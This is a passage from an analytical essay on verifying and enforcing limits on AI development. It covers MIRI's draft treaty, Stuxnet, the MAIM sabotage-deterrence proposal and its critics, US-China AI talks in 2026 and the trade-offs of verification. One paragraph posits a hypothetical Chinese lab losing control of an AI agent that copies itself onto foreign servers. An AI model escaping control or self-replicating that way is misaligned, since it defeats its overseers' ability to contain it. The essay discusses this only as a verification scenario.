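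Other critics accept the need for strict international control but want AI development to continue slowly under supervision. They argue that a ban on AI research would also hold back safety research, which benefits from experiments on more capable models. They also argue that an agreement meant to last for decades gives governments many chances to break away. To prevent this, the draft would require a departing member to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before leaving. Critics doubt that a great power would ever accept such a clause. According to the draft's own commentary, barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

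The research restrictions are also hard to verify. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) called this one of the plan's weak points. The draft estimates that top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to track many of them. But its commentary says that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI, and an intelligence agency would have little to look for.

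The draft bans large training runs but lets declared data centers keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have since taken over a substantial share of the research and development at Anthropic, so that assumption is outdated. If members may keep running such models, verifiers would have to confirm that declared data centers weren't training new ones and also know what the existing ones were working on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expected this second kind of check to be more intrusive, and warned that it might become impossible if AI advanced too far before an agreement took effect.

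## Stopping a violator: Stuxnet and the proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

MIRI's draft treaty would let members respond to a violation with measures ranging from sanctions to military strikes. Governments have used all of these measures against one another, each time with help from their intelligence agencies.

| Response | What agencies contribute | Earlier example | Usual legal position |
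|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Evidence that convinces the suspect without exposing a source | The SALT commission | Lawful |
| Public exposure | Declassified pictures and records | Iran's plant at Fordow, 2009 | Lawful |
| Sanctions | Names of front companies and suppliers | American chip controls | Often lawful, depending on trade treaties |
| Cyber sabotage | Access to the target's machines | Stuxnet, 2007–2010 | Disputed, and probably unlawful if it destroys equipment |
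| Military attack | Targets and damage estimates | Dair Alzour, 2007 | Unlawful except in self-defense or with UN authorization |

Starting with a private warning lets the accused state back down quietly, as the Soviet Union did when it removed the net over its test silo. But warnings and sanctions work slowly, and a training run may last only a month. A ban on selling chips to a cluster's owner also wouldn't stop the owner from using the chips already installed. If a run seems to be under way, the other members would do better to demand that the suspect switch the cluster off while inspectors examine it, and everyone should already know the penalty for refusing.

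Force also becomes much less useful once training ends, because the operator can copy the weights elsewhere. Bombing the data center would then destroy chips that could have run the model, but the model would survive.

An agency inside a rival's network can monitor the rival or sabotage it, but sabotage will probably expose the agency and end the monitoring. A rival that finds the agency's software can't be sure whether it was meant for monitoring or sabotage.

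### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. It interfered with the equipment controlling them while the operators saw normal readings. The United States and Israel have never officially admitted making it, but David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that they had made it together, in a program that began in 2006 under President George W. Bush and continued under President Barack Obama. The purpose was to slow Iran's progress toward a possible nuclear weapon without a war. American officials also hoped to persuade Israel that it didn't need to bomb the plant.

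The security company Symantec traced an early version of the worm to 2007. Most of the known damage came in late 2009 or early 2010. A Belarusian security company discovered the worm in June 2010, after it had spread to tens of thousands of computers unrelated to Natanz.

The best evidence of the damage comes from IAEA inspectors, who counted the installed centrifuges during visits to the plant. From their reports, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges within a few months. That was about 11% of the roughly 9,000 installed, which matches the figure in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). It was about a fifth of the 5,000 or so that Sanger reported were spinning at the time. Iran's centrifuges also often broke down without sabotage, so the worm may not have caused every failure.

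Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put the delay to Iran's program at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, disputed such claims in 2013. She pointed out that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown while the worm was supposedly active, and argued that the attack might have helped Iran by showing it where the plant was vulnerable.

The IAEA's figures support Barzashka on output. Iran produced about 1,130 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, between the agency's reports of November 2008 and November 2009, and about 1,420 kilograms over the next year. But Barzashka was comparing Iran's progress with its own past, while the officials were comparing it with what undamaged machines would have achieved, which nobody could observe. Production could have risen in 2010 and still have been lower than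 it would have been without Stuxnet, so the officials may have been right, although they were judging their own operation.

Iran recovered in any case, and by late 2013 it had more than 18,000 centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it removed about two-thirds of them while inspectors watched. That was more than ten times as many as Stuxnet had destroyed, though the comparison could slightly understate the worm's effect, since sabotage and sanctions may have helped bring Iran into negotiations.

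### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using the threat of sabotage to restrain AI development. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" would meet "preventive sabotage by rivals". The rivals would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities.

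The argument for MAIM is that a country that alone had superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, or might lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival, so they would disable the project before it finished. No government would start such a project, because it would expect this response. Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM both as a forecast of what states will do anyway and as a policy they should adopt and make more stable.

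For the threat to work, rivals must detect the project in time and be able to seriously damage it. The project's owner must believe the rivals would attack, and the attack must not grow into a major war. Critics have disputed whether each of these four conditions would be met.

### Seeing the project in time

A satellite can find a large data center but can't show how close its owner is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and buildings are poor guides to this because a better algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington in January 2025 with a strong model that it said had needed comparatively little computing power. Arnold expects errors in both directions. American analysts might see chips meant for a national cloud service as a bid for superintelligence,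 and then miss a real bid that relied on a new model design.

Hendrycks has suggested that rivals watch for "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems that do AI research without people, and treat it as a red line. David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* that a state that waited for this might have very little time left to act. He also expects developers to approach the line in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack.

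Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a vague threat can still deter. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid.

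Events since then support parts of both arguments. The share of Anthropic's research that AI does largely on its own rose steeply during 2026. The rise took months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expected, but no single week stands out as the moment to attack. A rival could follow the change because the figures became public, but a secret project would not publish such figures.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states use the threat of attack to make rivals accept inspections, rather than depend on espionage alone. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other sites, such as ones with no clear link to dangerous AI, but the rival would probably see that as blackmail.

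### Doing enough damage

Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects easy to disrupt because data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an objection he raised earlier with two RAND colleagues, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

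The number of targets depends on the attacker's aim. Crippling a whole national industry might well require hitting hundreds of sites, since Epoch AI had cataloged 96 large ones by late November and many smaller ones exist. To stop one very large training run, an attacker would only have to hit the few sites able to host it, if it knew which ones they were.

Interfering with training does less lasting harm. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might soon notice the interference and go back to an earlier saved version. Abecassis doubts that a weapon like Stuxnet would work much better against AI hardware, because the machines differ from site to site, several companies operate them, and an operator who noticed an attack could cut the power. In the war games he had seen, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects without stopping either, though he concedes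 that this is a small sample.

A delay can also make the next attempt harder to find, because by then better algorithms would let the developer train the same model on fewer chips.

Iran openly struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during a war in March 2026. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the largest campuses to become high-value targets in future wars.

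Ukraine then attacked Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in October. On 8 October a drone attack started a fire at its data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and completely shut down the site, which housed two of the company's supercomputers (Meduza, *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers*, 2026). A day later Yandex acknowledged that a strike in the Kaluga region had disabled several modules of another data center, and said it was very difficult to estimate when equipment would work again (Meduza, *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026). A third site, near Vladimir, went offline on 11 October. Kyiv described the attacks as retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets (Benson, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, 2026).

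Drones had thus hit three of Yandex's five Russian data centers in four days. Yet after the first strike, traffic on the company's network fell only to about 70% of normal, and it moved work to its other sites, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). An AI developer would have more trouble moving a large training run, which needs thousands of closely connected chips, because few companies keep a spare cluster of that size. The strikes are therefore fairly good evidence that an attacker can interrupt a project at a known site, but poor evidence about whether a state would dare to do so in peacetime, since Russia and Ukraine had been at war for more than four years.

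### Believing the threat

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would carry out a serious attack on American AI projects. The 2018 US nuclear policy review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data center would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer to accept the risk of American superintelligence, fail to recognize the danger, or hope to steal the model and keep up.

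*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the opposite possibility, that a government afraid of losing its country's independence might accept some risk of nuclear war to stop a rival. No government has faced this choice, so there is little evidence for either view.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state can make its threat believable gradually, starting with small acts of sabotage that show it is serious and leave time to negotiate. They also maintain that sabotage can deter even if the victim never finds out who did it. These replies are hard to reconcile, because a developer who mistakes an attack for a software fault loses some time but learns nothing about the rival's limits.

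The idea has moved closer to policy discussion in Washington. In August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* recommended that the US government rehearse how and when it might step in to keep China from building artificial general intelligence. Jacob Stokes of CNAS said the following week that agencies including the NSA should start working out what intelligence would justify such action. This advice comes from a research organization, so Beijing has no particular reason to treat it as a threat from the American government, though it might do so anyway.

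### Keeping the conflict small

Stuxnet did not start a war. Many analysts saw the cyberattacks on American banks that began in 2011 as Iranian retaliation, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over them. The exchange went little further at the time, but Iran had no nuclear weapons and a much weaker military than the United States.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with more recent American action against Iran's nuclear program. That precedent should worry them, because a second war followed within nine months of the June 2025 bombing.

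Mazarr and his colleagues warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with growing suspicion and might attack by mistake. A crude calculation shows why. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability $p$ that a rival is about to gain decisive power. An attack would succeed with probability $s$ and cost $C$ in retaliation, while success against a real threat would avoid a loss of $L$. On paper, attacking pays if

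$$p > \frac{C}{sL}.$$

If an attack had an even chance of success and the government thought domination would be ten times as bad as retaliation, it would need to be more than 20% sure to justify attacking. If it thought domination would be a hundred times as bad, the threshold would fall to 2%. If it thought the two were equally bad, no amount of evidence would justify attacking. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the decision depends on how bad leaders think domination would be compared with retaliation.

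Two of Mazarr's criticisms seem to conflict. He argues that the threat lacks credibility and that it would put both sides on a hair trigger, but it could do that only if they believed it. Both criticisms could be true if each government doubted that it would carry out its own threat but feared that the other would.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They propose reducing the dangers through talks about red lines, agreed escalation steps, and verification. Their point about the source is fair, but the proposal also asks governments to prepare attacks and announce conditions for launching them, which could make a mistake more likely.

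Better cybersecurity could make matters worse. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missiles alone. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney therefore suggests to people who favor MAIM that laboratories should not pursue security level 5. Laboratories that followed this advice would remain vulnerable to theft of their models as well as to sabotage.

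RAND researchers have proposed making attacks less useful instead. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States prepares its infrastructure and society to withstand attacks and misuse. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, so neither side would face a single moment when it must strike or lose. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly favors a more resilient AI industry and defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

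This approach would be calmer, but part of it would undermine an AI agreement. Mazarr's methods of protecting data centers include hiding and dispersing them, which inspectors would have trouble distinguishing from cheating. Spare capacity and air defenses at declared sites would give much of the same protection without hiding anything.

Delaney has put numbers on the forecast that MAIM will happen. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

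$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 25\%.$$

These estimates are one researcher's judgments. Raising each by ten percentage points changes the result to 39%, and lowering each by ten changes it to 15%. Even 39% is a weak basis for relying on MAIM alone.

### A substitute for an agreement or the penalty behind one

Sabotage can replace an agreement or help enforce one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage without an agreement as a separate regime, in which countries hold back because they fear what rivals would do. This regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it.

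Without an agreement, every government decides for itself which foreign project is too dangerous. An agreement could settle that in advance. Suppose members must declare every cluster above 10,000 H100s, and one of them refuses to let inspectors into a suspected site. The others would need good evidence that the cluster existed, but they wouldn't have to guess how close that state was to superintelligence, and everyone could see that it had refused. The accused state could also end the pressure by letting the inspectors in, whereas a state accused of seeking dominance has no such simple way to clear itself.

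Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote in TIME in 2023 that, to enforce an international moratorium, its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Abecassis would also draw the line much earlier than Hendrycks, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, because outsiders can monitor these more easily.

In their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja moved partway toward this position. They described MAIM as a way to get through "some years" until states could adopt a more verifiable arrangement, and its tools as "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements. They argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations.

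American and Soviet experience only partly supports this. The nuclear treaties gave neither side the right to attack a violator. The main penalty for a violation was that the other side could leave the treaty and build more weapons, which was enough as long as no violation could bring quick victory. An AI violation might bring quick victory, and then the right to leave would be worth little. If AI progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, the threat of leaving could still be enough.

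Force can also end the verification it is meant to support. Inspectors kept counting centrifuges at Natanz throughout the Stuxnet operation, but they haven't returned to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025. An agreement that allowed attacks would need to require a request for inspection before any attack and set terms for the inspectors' return afterward.

### What the law allows

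A measure is easiest to justify legally when the treaty itself authorizes it. Members might agree, for example, that a state caught hiding a cluster will receive no more chips until inspectors have visited. The violator would have no legal grounds to object, because it consented to this when it joined. However, such consent binds only members, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can agree in advance to let others bomb it. The clause in MIRI's draft that commits members not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression might therefore not make the attack lawful.

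A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but becomes lawful as a response to another state's breach. The rules are usually taken from articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Before acting, the injured state must normally call on the violator to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The countermeasure must aim to bring the violator back into compliance. It must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not involve force. The commission treated a breach of a disarmament treaty as injuring every member, because each member's restraint depends on that of the others. The same reasoning would probably apply to an AI agreement.

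Temporarily cutting a hidden data center's network connection might qualify as a countermeasure, but destroying its chips would not. A secret attack would also be hard to reconcile with the duty to warn first. A state could instead suspend its own obligations, for instance by shutting inspectors out of its own data centers, but that would damage the agreement it was trying to save.

The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. A cyber operation can count as force. The Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, reports that the legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defense center agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but were divided on whether it was an armed attack.

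Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as potentially justified self-defense, because a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could itself be an act of war. Their argument is better read as a case for changing the law than as a description of it. Training a model is not an armed attack, and even lawyers who accept self-defense before an attack usually require that the attack be imminent. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from eventually building a bomb, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The Council did not condemn Israel's bombing of the Syrian reactor in 2007, so Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that norms can shift.

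The Charter also prohibits threatening unlawful force, so a government could break the law just by announcing that it would bomb any rival data center engaged in an intelligence recursion. It would struggle to get the Security Council's permission for a strike, because the United States and China both have a veto. Unless one of them attacked first, the other would have no clear legal basis for striking its data centers, however strong the evidence of a violation.

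## The United States and China in 2026: the same agencies as competitors and possible verifiers

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to an American official, their leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither country promised to limit how it builds or trains AI models. By December, American intelligence officers were reportedly telling American AI companies where Chinese AI work was running into problems. If the two countries agree to limit AI development, officers from the same intelligence services would look for violations.

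### A dialogue and an incident channel

During President Trump's visit to China in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should discuss AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The first discussion took place in September, during trade negotiations in New York. China's commerce ministry confirmed it on 24 September but gave no details, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

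Xi was in Washington that week on a state visit, and afterward each government published its own account. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House as announcing a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks are not limited to machines that surpass people. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), lists the same two steps but calls the technology AI. It adds that the two armed forces will sign a memorandum on crisis communication. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details.

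The White House did not define "incident." Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, which could cover anything from the theft of a model to an AI agent running uncontrolled on the internet.

The governments also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the summit statements, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing would keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Kratsios would probably oppose an international inspectorate for AI, and Beijing might object to a purely bilateral one.

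In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The two countries were still setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

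Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Neither government appears to have reported a separate round of the AI dialogue that month.

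Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account doesn't include this promise, though it fits Xi's remark about human control. Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that principle to other major military operations. Compliance would be very hard to verify because a satellite photograph of a missile launch doesn't show whether an officer or a program chose the target.

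Xinhua's accounts of the two meetings do not mention verification, and neither do the White House statements on AI that reporters quoted. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the channel could lead to

There is a nuclear precedent for rivals agreeing on warnings before they agree on limits. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and they signed SALT I eight months later. But the accident agreement came out of the SALT talks, which had been going on since 1969, so the precedent does not show that agreeing on warnings leads to limits.

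An incident channel would also give intelligence agencies something to check. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an AI agent that copied itself onto foreign servers, Beijing might send Washington the time of the escape and the network addresses involved. The NSA could compare these with its own records. A match would be modest evidence that Beijing's reports are honest. If the NSA had seen the agent two weeks before the notice arrived, either Beijing had delayed the notice or the laboratory had not promptly told its own government. After enough notices, American analysts would have some idea of how far to trust Chinese declarations, and Chinese analysts could judge American notices the same way.

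They would probably keep these findings to themselves, because complaining about a late notice would reveal what the NSA can see. The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Who would do the checking

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Its report is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if the count began that day. Any president considering an AI agreement would ask Clayton whether the intelligence agencies he oversees could catch China cheating, so he would both advise on how to handle the technology and be the chief judge of whether a limit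 on it could work. The report would be a good place to estimate the smallest hidden Chinese computing cluster the agencies could find, although a public version would almost certainly omit the number.

China has no exact equivalent of Clayton. Its best-known intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, spies abroad and catches foreign spies at home, work that the United States divides mainly between the CIA and the FBI. The table shows what some agencies on both sides do now and what they might do under an agreement. Neither government has assigned them the jobs in the last column.

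| Body | Current work | Possible work under an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Recruits foreign sources, reportedly briefs American AI companies | Looking for undeclared Chinese clusters |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (US) | Restricts chip exports | Supplying records of chips sold abroad |
| Ministry of State Security (China) | Foreign espionage and counterespionage | Looking for undeclared American clusters |
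| People's Liberation Army (China) | Military satellites and interception | Photographing American data centers |
| National Development and Reform Commission (China) | Economic planning, including where data centers go | Compiling China's declarations |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates the internet and public AI services | Reporting which models companies offer |
| Ministry of Commerce (China) | Trade talks and export controls | Supplying records of chips sold abroad |

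Under an agreement, China's Ministry of State Security would have two conflicting jobs. It would be the natural agency to look for a hidden American cluster, but it would also investigate a Chinese technician who told foreigners about a hidden Chinese one. China's counterespionage law, which Beijing broadened in 2023, covers the unauthorized transfer of documents and data related to national security. Without an explicit exemption, an employee who answered an inspector's questions truthfully could be committing a crime.

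### CIA briefings for American companies

On 8 December the Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving American AI companies some top-secret intelligence and analysis to help them keep their lead over China. *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the report, which relied on one current and two former officials. According to them, a new CIA unit briefs the companies on China's AI strategy, on where Chinese work is advancing or struggling, and on which American technologies Chinese intelligence services are targeting. Two officials said the recipients were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI. The Post could not confirm which companies took part or how detailed the material was. Officials said Congress knew about the arrangement.

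The CIA's sharing of intelligence on Chinese AI with US technology firms reportedly reflects concern that China has used its own intelligence services to obtain American technology (The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026)). China's foreign ministry said the next day that it was "gravely concerned". Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused American agencies of treating competition as a security issue and stealing other countries' trade secrets. She also criticized attempts to gain a "technological monopoly", according to Global Times' *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026).

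The report doesn't prove theft, since the CIA could learn a good deal about Chinese AI from published research, satellite images and indiscreet officials. A warning that Chinese spies are after a particular technology is ordinary defensive work, and an AI agreement would need more of it, because stealing a model is a way around limits on training. But telling a company where its Chinese rivals are stuck is commercial help, even if the briefing contains no trade secret, because a company that knows a competitor can't get its new chips to work can use that to decide how much to spend and when to release a product.

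The two governments have tried to limit this kind of spying before. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The promise covered only hacking, so it would not apply to a briefing based on a human agent's report. It also left both governments free to spy for national security, and almost anything about advanced AI now counts as national security.

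### Why a competitor makes a doubtful witness

If the CIA unit found a hidden Chinese cluster, it would face conflicts of interest that a neutral inspectorate would not. The agent who reported the cluster might also be the unit's best source on Chinese research, and the unit might stay silent about the violation to avoid losing that source. It might also make an accusation based on weak evidence, because shutting down the cluster for a month of inspections would help the companies it briefs every week. Outsiders could not tell whether either motive had influenced the unit's decision, so they would suspect even an honest unit.

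In February 2026, American officials said that China had secretly carried out a nuclear explosive test in June 2020 and had tried to muffle its signal. China denied it. The CTBTO, which runs the test-ban monitoring network, said it had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. The accusation may still be right, because the network can miss a very small or well-muffled explosion. But other countries had to decide whether to believe a government that was considering new tests of its own.

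The briefings would also make China more reluctant to grant access. Chinese officials would have to assume that anything an American inspector learned inside a Chinese data center might reach OpenAI or Google. Washington could separate the analysts who judge compliance from those who brief companies, and make it a crime to pass on anything learned through the agreement, but Beijing could not check that the CIA kept them separate. American companies would have the same worry about Chinese inspectors, especially since a 2017 Chinese law requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work.

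An accusation from a competitor should therefore count for little until someone else has checked it. The competitor's evidence still has value, because rivals have the strongest reason to look for violations.

### Why proof of compliance can cost too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the need for monitoring often keeps rivals from limiting their weapons, even when both would save money by doing so. A state will not accept limits unless it can check whether its rival is keeping them, but letting a rival check may expose weaknesses that the rival could use in a later crisis or war. Sometimes no level of access is enough to reassure one side without leaving the other too exposed to attack.

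A simplified version needs only one line. A state should accept an agreement if

$$B > pL + qS.$$

Here $B$ is the benefit of mutual restraint, $p$ is the chance that the rival cheats without anyone noticing in time, and $L$ is the resulting loss. The chance that access exposes something the rival can exploit is $q$, and the loss from that is $S$. More access lowers $p$ but raises $q$.

Suppose a government values the agreement at 10 and would lose 40 from a missed violation and 20 from an exploited secret. The probabilities below are invented.

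| Access | $p$ | $q$ | $pL + qS$ | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 5% | 12 + 1 = 13 | No |
| A few agreed sensors at declared sites | 15% | 15% | 6 + 3 = 9 | Yes |
| Inspectors free to go anywhere | 2.5% | 70% | 1 + 14 = 15 | No |

Only the middle arrangement works, and only narrowly. The other government must also accept it, and its numbers will differ. If that government would lose 30 from an exploited secret, the total for the middle arrangement rises to 10.5 and the two governments reach no deal.

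Several of the older cases fit this account. Seismic stations could detect a nuclear explosion without revealing much about the bomb, so states were willing to share the readings. In Iraq, UNSCOM's intercepts also put Saddam Hussein's life at risk, and Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years. The theory is less helpful for predicting which agreements will succeed, because nobody can measure these quantities beforehand. A government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always claim that $q$ is too high.

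For AI, the theory favors starting with checks that reveal little. From a count of the chips in each country, a rival would learn roughly what researchers such as Epoch AI already estimate. Access to the machines would expose more, and it would harm the host sooner than access to a missile silo would. A company can immediately use what it learns about how a competitor trains its models, while a military can exploit a silo's weakness only in a war.

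### Better analysis also reveals more secrets

Daley argues that AI makes this trade-off worse. The problems that verifiers have always had start to feed one another:

1. Inspectors ask for detailed readings, which could give away the host's secrets.
2. The host blurs or withholds some of them, which leaves room for cheating.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home point to the remaining doubt and demand more access.
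4. Better AI tools extract more from whatever the host does hand over, so the host blurs the readings further.

Power readings are a good example. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips compute together and then pause briefly to combine their results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. That rhythm could help an inspector tell training from answering customers' questions. It could also help a competitor estimate the size of the model. If 20,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed take 10 seconds for each step, and the analyst guesses that each step covers 16 million tokens, the number of weights in use is about

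$$\frac{20{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times 10}{6 \times (1.6 \times 10^{7})} \approx 8 \times 10^{11},$$

or 800 billion. The guess about tokens could be well off, but a good analyst with months of readings could narrow it down. Reporting only daily totals would hide the rhythm from the competitor and the inspector alike.

In the invented example, better analysis of the same sensors might cut $p$ from 15% to 10% but raise $q$ from 15% to 40%. The total would rise from 9 to 12, and a government that had been willing to sign would refuse, even though it would be more likely to catch a cheater.

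This result occurs only if the readings leave the building. A computer vetted by both sides could analyze the detailed readings on site and release only a verdict, such as "no training above the threshold this week". Daley also mentions chips that could use cryptography to report how they have been used without disclosing the training method. With such equipment, better analysis could lower $p$ while leaving $q$ unchanged. But nobody has yet built a version that Washington and Beijing both trust, so Daley's warning seems sound for the next few years.

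Daley also doubts whether the countries would want the same thing, writing, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." The agreement he analyzes would only require each side to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. It would reduce the danger of surprise without capping AI. Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to last. But if a big enough lead could become permanent, the country in front would lose by warning its rival.

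### Would China cheat?

Shih and colleagues are more hopeful in their November paper on American and Chinese cooperation. The 12 researchers include Wang Dong of Peking University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. They draw lessons from past cooperation, then examine how to turn broad goals, such as "China will develop AI responsibly", into claims that someone can check, such as "this site ran no training above $10^{25}$ FLOP in March". They then discuss three complementary ways of checking, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and how the two countries could develop the tools together so that both trust them.

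Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American research organization. They write that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in the best models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else.

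Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without changing anything an inspector could count. They argue that inspections and ceilings don't suit computing time, model weights, engineers or electricity. A footnote states that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote this part of the article, from ideas that came up in one author's conversation with it. That is no reason to reject the argument, but the argument treats very different things as if they were alike. Inspectors would have little hope of policing what people ask a model to do, but chips and electricity are physical, and a data center operator can account for both. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want Washington to use chokepoints such as chipmaking machines and advanced packaging against China. If a supply chain is narrow enough to restrict,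 it should also be possible to count at least the chips that pass through it.

Their evidence about China's intentions comes mostly from trade. They write that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid the obligations. The American accusations about smuggled chips and copied models suggest a similar willingness to get around rules, but Beijing had never agreed to follow the American rules and company terms in question.

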